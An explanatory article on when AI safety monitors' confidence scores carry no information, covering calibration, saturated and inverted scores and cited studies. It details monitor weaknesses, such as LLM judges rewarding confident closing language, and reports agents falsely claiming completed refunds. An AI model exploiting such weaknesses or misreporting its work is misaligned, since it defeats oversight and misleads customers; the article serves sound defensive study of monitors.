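# What to do when a safety monitor's confidence scores carry no information

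## What a monitor's score is for and when it is empty

A safety monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the ones that look harmful. Some monitors are small classifiers. Others are probes, which read the AI system's internal activations, or language models prompted or trained to act as judges. A deployed monitor has to find a few harmful items among a very large number of harmless ones.

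A monitor usually gives each item a verdict, flag or pass, and a numerical score. In OpenAI's documentation for its guardrails software, for example, the moderation check returns a field named "flagged", which is true or false, and a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The sample output shows 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence. In its current developer guide, OpenAI describes moderation scores for both the user's input and the model's reply, and tells developers to review the results before they show the reply to anyone.

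The number can come from several places. Many monitors are guard models, language models that developers have trained specifically for moderation, and these answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes the word, the model computes a raw value, a logit, for each candidate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the standard recipe, which rescales the logits of the two label words so that they sum to one:

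p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the probability of the "unsafe" token as the score for every text guard it tests. Prompted judges more often give their score as a number in their written answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) asks its judges for a suspicion rating from 1 to 10 and averages five answers for the models run locally.

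A score can express how harmful an item looks or how sure the monitor is of its verdict, and people often confuse the two. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of language models as content moderators, separates them by defining confidence in the verdict as max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of a flag. An item with p = 0.03 looks harmless, and the monitor is 97% sure that it should pass. If the monitor flags items at 0.5 or above, p and confidence are identical for every flagged item. With a threshold of 0.3, they differ for flagged items below 0.5. An item at 0.35 then has a confidence of 0.65, while an item at 0.5 looks more harmful but has a confidence of only 0.5.

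### What deployers do with the number

The most familiar way to use a monitor's score is to compare it with a threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page describes a comment platform that scores comments for harmfulness with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and sets the threshold at 0.8 by default. Someone whose comment scores above that gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version is still above the threshold, the platform withholds it and queues it for moderators, who see the score next to the text.

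People can also use the score to decide what to read first in such a queue. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, recommends against fully automated moderation, saying the models make too many errors, and suggests using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review. A moderator who has two thousand flags and time to read two hundred wants to see the worst ones first.

A monitor's score can also determine which cases are handled without a human. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies guards for AI agents whose danger score determines whether an action runs automatically or waits for human review. On its hard test set, when Anthropic's Haiku model supplied the scores, the best setting was to send every action to the human, so the scores were of no use for choosing which actions to automate. With scores from the stronger Sonnet model, a small fraction of actions could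 run automatically. Hu tests the same use by automating only the half of the verdicts with the highest confidence. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on that half was 8.4%, against 17.3% over all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from about 32% to 24.7%.

All of this depends on the score rising with harm or with the likelihood that the verdict is correct. A monitor can reach good verdicts without such a score.

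### A monitor in numbers

Suppose an AI service receives 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests a day, and its monitor sorts them like this:

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 2,090 | 98,010 | 100,100 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 90%. It is also called recall, sensitivity, hit rate or true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 2%. These two rates make up the monitor's operating point at its current threshold. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 2,090, or 4.3%.

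That last figure is very low mainly because harmful requests are so rare in the traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or 98%. Pramod and colleagues avoid summary measures that depend on precision because a benchmark contains a far larger share of harmful items than a deployment would see. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The monitor above is right on 98.0% of requests, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%.

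Catch rate and false-alarm rate describe one threshold. To judge the score across all thresholds, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading. Draw one harmful and one harmless item at random, and write S1 and S0 for their harmfulness scores. Then

AUROC = P(S1 > S0) + ½P(S1 = S0)

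*CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* explains how AUROC treats ties in its account of how to grade programs that predict disease-causing gene variants. This treatment matters for monitors because a monitor that gives every item the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5, entirely from ties, and 0.5 means no ability to rank. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) notes that the curve does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of the score. Compressing every score into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 while keeping the order therefore does not change the AUROC.

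The same formula gives the correctness AUROC when S1 is the monitor's confidence on a correct verdict and S0 is its confidence on an incorrect one. This measure comes from psychology. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish how well a person performs a task from how well that person's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. They point out that someone can be highly confident overall and have hardly any of the second ability.

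A harmfulness score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of calibration for verdicts is expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting the verdicts into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues computed it for nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average error of any guard was 14.4% for classifying user prompts and 11.4% for classifying model replies. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

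A well-calibrated monitor can still rank its flags badly. A monitor that gave each of its 2,090 flags a harm probability of 0.043 could be perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores would be useless for deciding which to read first.

### Informative verdict, informative score

Does a flag mean anything? The natural way to answer is in odds. Before the monitor has read a request, the odds that it is harmful are 100 to 100,000, or 1 to 1,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

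0.90 / 0.02 = 45

Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests, and *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, stresses that it does not depend on how common the disease is. The odds after a flag are therefore 45 to 1,000, which is the 90 to 2,000 in the table. A pass lowers them to about 1 to 9,800. The verdict is informative even though 96% of the flags are wrong, because it narrows 100,100 requests to 2,090 that still include nine tenths of those the monitor is meant to catch.

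Whether the score adds anything once the verdict is known is another matter, and it concerns only what happens inside the smaller haystack. Bayes' rule applies a second time:

odds(harm | flag, score s) = odds(harm | flag) × P(s | right flag) / P(s | wrong flag)

If the score has the same distribution on right flags as on wrong ones, the last fraction is 1 for every value of s, and the odds stay at 90 to 2,000. A flag at 0.99 then has the same 4.3% chance of being right as a flag at 0.61. A reviewer who reads the 200 top-scoring flags will find 8.6 harmful requests on average, the same as in 200 flags picked at random. Rescaling the score or dividing it into bands doesn't change the odds, because the fraction is still 1. Raising the threshold among these flags discards right and wrong ones in equal proportion.

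With an informative score, by contrast, half of the right flags might score above 0.9, but only one in twenty of the wrong flags would. The top group would then contain 45 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a precision of 31%. After 145 items, a reviewer who started with this group would have seen half of the harmful requests the monitor caught. The other 45 would be among the remaining 1,945 flags, where precision is 2.3%.

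*CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* calls evidence from the thresholded verdict "global" and evidence from the particular score "local". It warns clinicians that a gene variant scoring barely above the cutoff almost certainly deserves less weight than the average for all variants above it. In the example just given, the top group has a local likelihood ratio of 450 and the rest about 24, and the figure of 45 is an average over both. The paper treats such variation as a reason to prefer local evidence. When the score is empty, every flag has the same likelihood ratio of 45, so the score adds nothing to the verdict.

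So a monitor can pass the first test and fail the second, and the usual headline number will not reveal it. Take the verdict itself as a score, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Its AUROC on the example traffic is

0.90 × 0.98 + ½(0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.94

which counts as "strong" on the scale that Gneiting and Vogel propose. A monitor whose score contained nothing beyond the verdict would post that figure. The correctness AUROC is just as easy to fool if one computes it over all verdicts at once, because 98,000 right passes and 2,000 wrong flags swamp everything else. A monitor that was equally sure of all its passes, and equally but less sure of all its flags, would reach 0.997 without any ability to tell one flag from another. The comparison has to stay among the flags.

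### Five conditions

People call a monitor's scores "broken" in at least five situations. In the first four in the table, the verdict is still usable, with one qualification about saturation. The examples refer to the running monitor's harmfulness scores on flagged requests, except in the last row, where the verdicts themselves differ.

| Condition | Example | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated but well ranked | Flags at 0.99 are right 30% of the time, flags at 0.90 only 2% | Usable | Good for ordering, wrong as a probability |
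| Saturated | 2,050 of the 2,090 flags score 0.99 | Usable if the pile-up is confined to flags | Almost nothing |
| Flat | Scores run from 0.6 to 0.99, and flags are right 4.3% of the time at every level | Usable | Nothing |
| Inverted | Right flags average 0.80, wrong flags 0.95 | Usable | Misleading as it stands |
| Constant verdict | The monitor flags 99,000 harmless requests and all 100 harmful ones | Not usable | May still rank |

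Miscalibration is the mildest of these faults, but people often mistake it for the others. All six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were overconfident. Dividing each model's logit by a single fitted constant, its temperature, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the ranking of items. Dedicated guards can have the same defect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard is among the strongest classifiers it tested, yet makes substantially more errors at above 90% confidence than the best-calibrated guard. Calibration can also be the main difference between two monitors. In tests on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) attributes the main advantage of its larger specialised decision models over single-pass language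 models to lower calibration error (0.015 to 0.051, against 0.10 to 0.18) rather than to better ranking of attacks. A deployer with some labelled data can correct a miscalibrated score and keep using it.

Saturation, where nearly all scores sit at the maximum, is a more serious problem. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) asked small language models to answer questions and rate their own confidence numerically. Between 87% and 97% of the ratings were at the maximum, so they could not rank most of the answers. The ratings still predicted correctness better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527 to 0.683, but only because of the few that fell below the maximum. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four models reported their confidence after each step of a chain of reasoning. Their average confidence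 at the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%, and confidence that the reasoning was on track dropped by ten points or more in at most 8.7% of the faulty chains. Both studies tested models rating their own work, which differs somewhat from what a monitor does.

Pramod and colleagues found saturation in actual monitors, and their results explain the qualification in the table. If a fraction φ of harmless items receives the maximum suspicion score, any threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least φ. One of their experimental monitors gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, which would mean 25,000 false alarms a day on the example traffic. Another could not get its false-alarm rate below 63% on prompt-injection attacks. The likelihood ratio of 45 does not change if saturation is confined to items the monitor already flags, but when saturation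 includes this much harmless traffic, the verdict loses value along with the score.

A flat score is easier to miss because it still varies, as an informative score would. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) comes close to an example. It derives a deception score from how strongly a model reports believing its own statement, and checks the score against responses that a separate monitor had labelled deceptive. On one test set, the score reached an AUROC of 0.884 for a Qwen model. For a second model, the same method gave 0.600, with a confidence interval that extended down to 0.500, which is chance level. That sample had only 27 deceptive responses, so the score may be weak rather than flat, but a deployer who had validated it only on Qwen would not have known that it performed worse on the second model.

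An inverted score still carries information, but with the wrong sign. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes for gene-expression measurements that reversing the sign turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. Uncorrected, the score is worse than none, because a reviewer who starts with the highest scores sees the false alarms first. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a receiver operating characteristic curve is concave exactly when the probability of the event never falls as the score rises, and they regard that condition as the justification for ranking by a score. Reversing the score restores the order only while the inversion lasts, and how long it lasts depends on what caused it.

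A monitor that gives nearly every item the same verdict can still have informative confidence scores. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones. Such a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, which would move the example's odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1.09 in 1,000. Yet keeping only the more confident half of its verdicts lowered the error rate by more than random selection did, as it did for every model in the comparison. This is the reverse of the monitor in the running example, whose scores are uninformative, so a different cutoff may turn Llama's scores into a useful verdict.

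## How scores become saturated or inverted

A saturated score usually begins as a number with plenty of detail in it. The formula for a guard model's p(unsafe) depends only on the gap between its two logits, d = z(unsafe) − z(safe). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^z(unsafe) gives

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

| Gap d | p(unsafe) | Odds of "unsafe" | To two decimals | With the gap divided by 4 |
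|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 7 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 1,097 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 162,755 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Between gaps of 7 and 12, the odds grow by a factor of 148, while the probability moves by less than a thousandth. The three items are still in the right order, and anyone who has the unrounded probability can recover the gap as ln(p / (1 − p)). The last column shows how a temperature of 4 spreads such scores out so that people can read them.

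The damage comes later, when software drops the digits, or earlier, when the gap is huge on easy and hard items alike.

### Detail lost at the interface

Rounding to two decimals turns every gap above about 5.3 into a score of 1.00. The number format can have the same effect even without deliberate rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a probability stored that way becomes exactly 1 once the gap passes about 6.2.

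The most extreme form of rounding is to keep only the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores a judge by the probability of its "yes" tokens as a share of "yes" and "no" together. It describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of that score and leaves it out of the main comparison because it produces many ties. A commercial interface used in the same work returned log-probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens. If the opposing label is not among them, the deployer learns only that it was less likely than the twentieth token, which gives a minimum for the gap between the two labels but not its actual size.

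This kind of loss is the easiest to repair, because the model computed the missing digits. A deployer who runs the model can store the logits, and one who uses it through an API can sometimes request log-probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this helps judges that rate answers from 1 to 9. When they kept only the most likely rating, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs it compared and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. They then averaged all nine ratings, weighted by probability. On the tied pairs, the averages were 72% and 69% accurate, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

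### Verdicts settled before the model writes them

Storing more digits doesn't help if the model has already made up its answer by the time it reaches the verdict. Many judges write out their reasoning first. The probability that such a judge flags item x is then an average over all the reasoning r it might have written:

P(flag | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(flag | x, r)

The score a deployer reads off the verdict token is P(flag | x, r), the probability of a flag given the input x and the one piece of reasoning r that the model wrote. If every piece of reasoning ends in a clear conclusion, this score is always close to 0 or 1. An item that is flagged in half of the model's possible reasoning can therefore get the same score near 1 as an item that is flagged in all of it.

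*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a case of saturation in a study of language models as fact-checkers. The study tested whether a judge that gave a one-sided verdict had come close to answering "conflicting". The first attempt forced the judge to reply with a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments, and the letters for the other three verdicts had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. A score computed from the verdict letters alone would have been 1 to ten decimal places.

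The second attempt used the judge's normal output, a fixed JSON format with a reasoning field followed by a verdict field. Over 279 replies, the probability of the verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. "Conflicting" ranked second in only one reply. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports the same saturation in JSON output, with 99.4% to 100% of probabilities above 0.999.

Those figures mean little because they describe how reliably the judge copied down its own conclusion. The same experiment happened to include a second provider's run of the judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, on the same cases with the same prompt and no random sampling. The two providers' verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 cases, so a verdict with a probability of at least 0.99998 had roughly a one in five chance of changing when the model ran on another provider's servers.

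*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safety guard for text and images that reasons before it answers, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the threshold had to keep the false-alarm rate to 1%, the guard retained only about a tenth of its catch rate. A guard without a reasoning step had a calibration error of 4.3%, and discarding the less confident half of its verdicts cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The two guards also differ in their underlying model and training objective, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

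Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of reasoning better, since they ran the same judges with and without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's ratings fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it reasoned first. When it had to choose between two answers, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when its ratings were averaged, but it got worse at choosing directly between two answers.

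In principle, a deployer can recover the average over r by running the judge several times and counting flags, but this works only to the extent that resampling the reasoning changes the verdict. For the image-and-text guard, resampling changed just 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, so for most items the count would be as extreme as the original score. The guard's internal activations contained more information than its score. A one-dimensional classifier fitted to the activations at the moment of the verdict reached an AUROC of 0.909 on text and 0.750 on images. A deployer would need access to the weights and some labelled examples to extract this information.

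### Training that widens the gap

Ordinary classifier training keeps widening the gap between the two labels' logits even after the model classifies every training item correctly. The standard loss on a correctly labelled item is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the correct label's logit minus the other's. That is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0009 at 7 and 0.000006 at 12. The loss never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it a little by making its scores more extreme. More extreme scores raise the loss only on items the model gets wrong, and a model that has memorised its training data gets none of those items wrong.

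Reinforcement learning can produce saturation even on items that are truly uncertain. Suppose 70% of items of a certain kind are harmful and the training pays 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A monitor that flags such items with probability p earns on average

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. An honest 0.7 would earn less. Unless something else in the training rewards doubt, the best policy is to flag every time.

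A different scoring method can avoid part of the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a generative model of each class fits the text, whereas most guards learn to output a label. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error of the guards compared, 0.0875.

Whether anything can be recovered depends on how training changed the order of the scores. If training stretched all the gaps by roughly the same proportion, a fitted temperature can reverse it. If it left hard items with gaps as wide as those of easy items, no rescaling can separate them.

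### Stated confidence and round numbers

Scores also cluster when a judge writes its confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

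When this many flags share a score, a threshold can't separate them. If a monitor's flags clustered like Gemini's answers, about 1,430 of the 2,090 flags in the running example would share the top score, and a reviewer with time for 200 would have to pick among them at random.

Scores that cluster on a few values can still carry information. The same six models had correctness AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so their few values still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Changing the scale also recovered some of the lost resolution. Every model's confidence tracked its accuracy more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models still gave numbers near the top.

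Stated confidence can also be insensitive to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was between 0.1 and 100 points, and the confidence the models reported hardly changed with the penalty. On a very hard exam, ten models reported average confidences between 51% and 94%, with calibration errors of 47% to 85%. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities. Neither source is reliably better, so a deployer has to check the one in use.

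### Guard models in 2024 and judges since

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues is the broadest early record of saturation in safety monitors. Besides the crowding between 90% and 100% described earlier, it showed how little a guard's confidence could depend on the content. WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability to "safe" when the user's message was a single space. The word "unsafe" alone lowered Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%. When the researchers replaced the AI system's reply with a space, Llama-Guard3 gave it a 62.9% chance of being safe after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score for the reply depended partly on the prompt.

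Attacks made calibration worse. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 score (a combination of catch rate and precision) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on replies written by Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies written by another model, Solar. Fitting a temperature on one small dataset slightly improved calibration for most guards but worsened it for MD-Judge.

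These findings all concern calibration. The study showed that the scores were overconfident and clustered in a narrow range, but it didn't measure whether flags scored 0.99 were right more often than flags scored 0.95, so it remains unclear whether the scores carried any information.

One repair for monitors whose verdicts lean heavily towards one label is to estimate the lean and subtract it from every item's score. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends a correction of this kind, fitted on a small unlabelled sample, to find out whether a model that gives everything the same label lacks the ability to tell the classes apart or just has a badly placed cutoff. This is a sensible first step for a monitor that flags nearly everything, like Llama-3.1-8B in Hu's comparison. Because the correction shifts every score by the same amount, it can fix verdicts but can't improve how the monitor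 ranks items. It also goes wrong when most of the sample really does belong to one class, and deployed traffic is extremely unbalanced in this way. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, a batch correction raised WildGuard's calibration error from 4.4% to 25.2%, and Liu and colleagues suspect such imbalances are the reason it did poorly overall.

Newer general-purpose judges are overconfident too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 350 pairs of answers in which one answer was objectively correct. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 49.7% of the time. Its calibration error was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for token probabilities and 47% for the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed. When it was wrong, repeated samples mostly gave the same wrong verdict. The best judge in the main comparison, Qwen3-235B, was right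 77.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 11.8%.

### How a change in traffic inverts a score

Saturated scores are uninformative because they are the same for every input. Scores can become inverted even if they looked sensible in testing and the monitor has not changed since.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens, using a study of brain scans. Let c be the monitor's confidence in its verdict, and let z be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A useful confidence score has a positive covariance with z. Let q be the share of items flagged, and let μ1 and μ0 be the average confidence on flags and passes, respectively. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the medical name for precision, the share of flags that are right, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of passes that are right.

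The law of total covariance splits Cov(c, z) into the average covariance inside each verdict and the covariance between the averages of the two verdicts. The second piece is easy to compute. Average confidence is μ1 with probability q and μ0 otherwise, so it deviates from its overall mean by (1 − q)(μ1 − μ0) on flags and by −q(μ1 − μ0) on passes. Average correctness deviates in the same way, with PPV and NPV in place of μ1 and μ0. Multiplying the deviations and averaging over flags and passes gives

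[q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q²](μ1 − μ0)(PPV − NPV) = q(1 − q)(μ1 − μ0)(PPV − NPV)

The full decomposition is therefore

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ1 − μ0)(PPV − NPV) + q·Cov(c, z | flag) + (1 − q)·Cov(c, z | pass)

The first term is positive whenever the monitor is more confident in the type of verdict, flag or pass, that is right more often on the current traffic, even if the monitor can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong. The other two terms measure whether confidence separates right from wrong verdicts, one among the flags and the other among the passes, which is what a reviewer would want to know.

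On traffic that is entirely harmless, every flag is wrong and every pass is right. PPV is 0 and NPV is 1. Correctness doesn't vary within either verdict, so both within-verdict terms vanish, and what remains is

Cov(c, z) = −q(1 − q)(μ1 − μ0)

If the monitor states flags more confidently than passes, this is negative. Its highest confidence falls on its errors, however well it understands harm.

A little harmful traffic barely changes that. Suppose the monitor from the running example, with its 90% catch rate and 2% false-alarm rate, attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every flag and 0.90 to every pass.

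| | Balanced test set (50% harmful) | Deployed traffic (0.1% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 97.8% | 4.3% |
| Passes that are right (NPV) | 90.7% | 99.99% |
| Covariance of confidence and correctness | +0.0009 | −0.0010 |
| Correctness AUROC, all verdicts | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| Correctness AUROC, flags only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In testing, the confidence looks modestly useful. In deployment it looks almost perfectly inverted. Among the flags it was empty all along. The sign of the first term changes where PPV equals NPV, and for catch rate s and false-alarm rate f that happens when

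(harmful share / harmless share)² = f(1 − f) / (s(1 − s))

This monitor's crossing point is a harmful share of 32%, which is lower than the 50% in a balanced test set but far higher than the share in any ordinary deployment.

The AUROC of a harmfulness score doesn't have this weakness, because it compares harmful items with harmless ones and so doesn't depend on their proportions. The problem affects confidence in the verdict and any correctness measure that combines flagged and passed items.

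### The brain-MRI study

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues gave 3,888 brain-scan slices to eight open-weight models that can read images, two of which reason before answering. Each model had to label each slice as showing a tumour or gross abnormality or not, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, supplied 1,206 of the slices, and 70% of these showed annotated disease. The other 2,682 came from healthy volunteers, so they correspond to traffic that is all harmless.

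Gemma-4-12B is the clearest case. Across patients and healthy volunteers, its average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it reported one that wasn't there. For both correct and incorrect "no" answers, the average was 0.905. Its average confidence varied with which answer it gave, but not with whether that answer was right. Among healthy volunteers, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.82. For all eight models, this correlation had opposite signs in the two groups, although for a couple it was close to zero among the patients.

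The researchers then tried every possible confidence threshold on the patients' slices, after the fact, to see how many answers a hospital could accept at a given error rate. At a 5% error rate, it could accept none from any model. At 10%, it could accept answers on 24.4% of the slices from Gemma-4-12B and on no more than 2.5% from any other model. They compared this with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts a whole class of answers, such as every "tumour". At 20%, that rule kept more slices than the best threshold for two models. For Gemma-4-12B, the rule kept 51.9% and the threshold 48.3%. For MedGemma-4B, the rule kept 35.2% and the threshold kept none. MedGemma-4B appeared to be more confident in its less reliable answer.

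Confidence was still useful in some cases. Its average can be nearly equal for right and wrong answers even when the most confident answers are more reliable. With a 20% error limit, the confidence threshold kept 57.8% of slices for Qwen3.6-27B, while the simple rule kept none. The model's "tumour" answers were wrong just over 20% of the time, so a little sorting by confidence was enough to bring them under the limit. With a 10% limit, the threshold kept 24.4% of slices for Gemma. This must also come from differences in confidence among slices with the same answer, since at least 14% of every model's "tumour" answers were wrong.

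The two groups of scans differ not only in disease but also in the scanners used and whether the images show the skull. To remove those differences, the researchers used only the patients' slices and reweighted them to vary the share that were positive. When 70% of slices were positive, 17% of Gemma's "tumour" answers were wrong, and when 10% were positive, 81% were wrong. At the running example's 0.1%, the same calculation gives 99.8% wrong.

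The algebra also applies to safety monitors, since it holds for any yes-or-no verdict with a confidence attached. So does the warning about validating on one kind of traffic. On healthy volunteers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% error limit without deferring a single case, yet it found only 4% of the tumours. A monitor that almost never flags would look just as safe on harmless requests. The specific numbers don't transfer to safety monitors. The labels came from outlines of diseased tissue, and no radiologist read each slice, so some "errors" may have been reasonable answers. Average confidences by outcome were also available for only four of the eight models. Operators have to check their own logs to learn whether a given safety monitor is more confident in its flags or in its passes.

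### Judges that trust a confident tone

A score can also invert because the monitor relies on a cue that the worst cases share with the best ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents that handle customer requests for airlines, shops and phone companies. Sometimes an agent tells the customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund. Advani calls this false success and distinguishes it from honest failure, where the agent admits it couldn't do the job. Among 9,876 runs, there were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 8,146 real successes, and the rest were ambiguous.

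Five language models, each with five different prompts, judged whether the agent had completed its task in a sample of about 300 runs. Advani combined each verdict and its stated confidence into a single score for failure. The best configuration at separating false from real success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed, reached an AUROC of 0.640, and many others were close to 0.5. Sonnet reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, which even the agents hadn't seen.

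The AUROC for separating false success from honest failure was 0.18 to 0.30 in all 25 combinations. The judges gave higher failure scores to agents that admitted failure than to agents that claimed a success they hadn't achieved. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would score them alike, giving an AUROC of 0.5. The result is still alarming for anyone who ranks runs by this score, because the failures that customers can't see for themselves end up at the bottom of the ranking.

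The judges seem to have taken confident closing language as evidence of success. Runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" scored 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs that ended with an admission, regardless of what had happened. Removing the last message raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so tone was not the only factor. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges saw only lists of software calls with no closing message. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.537 at best. Sonnet's was 0.368, and it fell to 0.274 when the prompt explained that an agent can't change anything by only reading data. On this benchmark, the judges apparently treated longer and more complex sequences as a sign of success.

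Much simpler detectors did better. Advani trained small classifiers on word frequencies and, for AppWorld, on the sequence of software calls. On tasks absent from training, they scored 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld. But detectors trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.67 to 0.70. They needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain to get back to about 0.8. Rewriting honest failures in a confident tone flipped the verdicts of both detectors and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

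Advani also reports that the customer-service detector found 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs, against 13% for the best judge, but this overstates the difference because the two were tested on different samples. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's sample and about 7% of the detector's. Even a perfect ranking of the judge's sample could have found only about 21% of them in the top tenth. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so the detector's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison. Half of the runs the detector flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms.

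### Why reversing the score is unsafe

Reversing an inverted score repairs it if the score is inverted among the flags themselves and stays inverted. The inversions described here don't meet that condition.

The monitor with a confidence of 0.95 on flags and 0.90 on passes has a correctness AUROC of 0.003 on deployed traffic. Reversing its confidence raises this to 0.997, but only by rating every pass above every flag. A deployer who acted on the reversed scores and overruled the flags would be right 2,000 times out of 2,090, but would let through all 90 harmful requests that the monitor had caught, the same result as using a monitor that never flags anything. Reversal also doesn't help a reviewer decide which flags to read first, because all flags still have the same score.

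Reversing the confidence scores would also fail during a coordinated attack, when the monitor is needed most. If an attack made half of the traffic in some part of the system harmful, 97.8% of the flags there would be correct, and the reversed confidence would have an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance. The deployer couldn't tell from the scores alone that this had happened. They would need to know the harmful share to decide whether to reverse the scores, and estimating that share is a large part of the monitor's purpose.

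Whether to reverse the customer-service judges' scores depends on which runs are in the queue. In a queue of known failures, reversal would raise the AUROC for finding false successes from 0.18–0.30 to 0.70–0.82. Against real successes, it would lower Sonnet's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.360. If Sonnet's results held across the whole collection, where real successes outnumber honest failures by more than ten to one, its AUROC would be about 0.6 unreversed and 0.4 reversed, so reversal would help with sorting complaints but hurt with monitoring all traffic.

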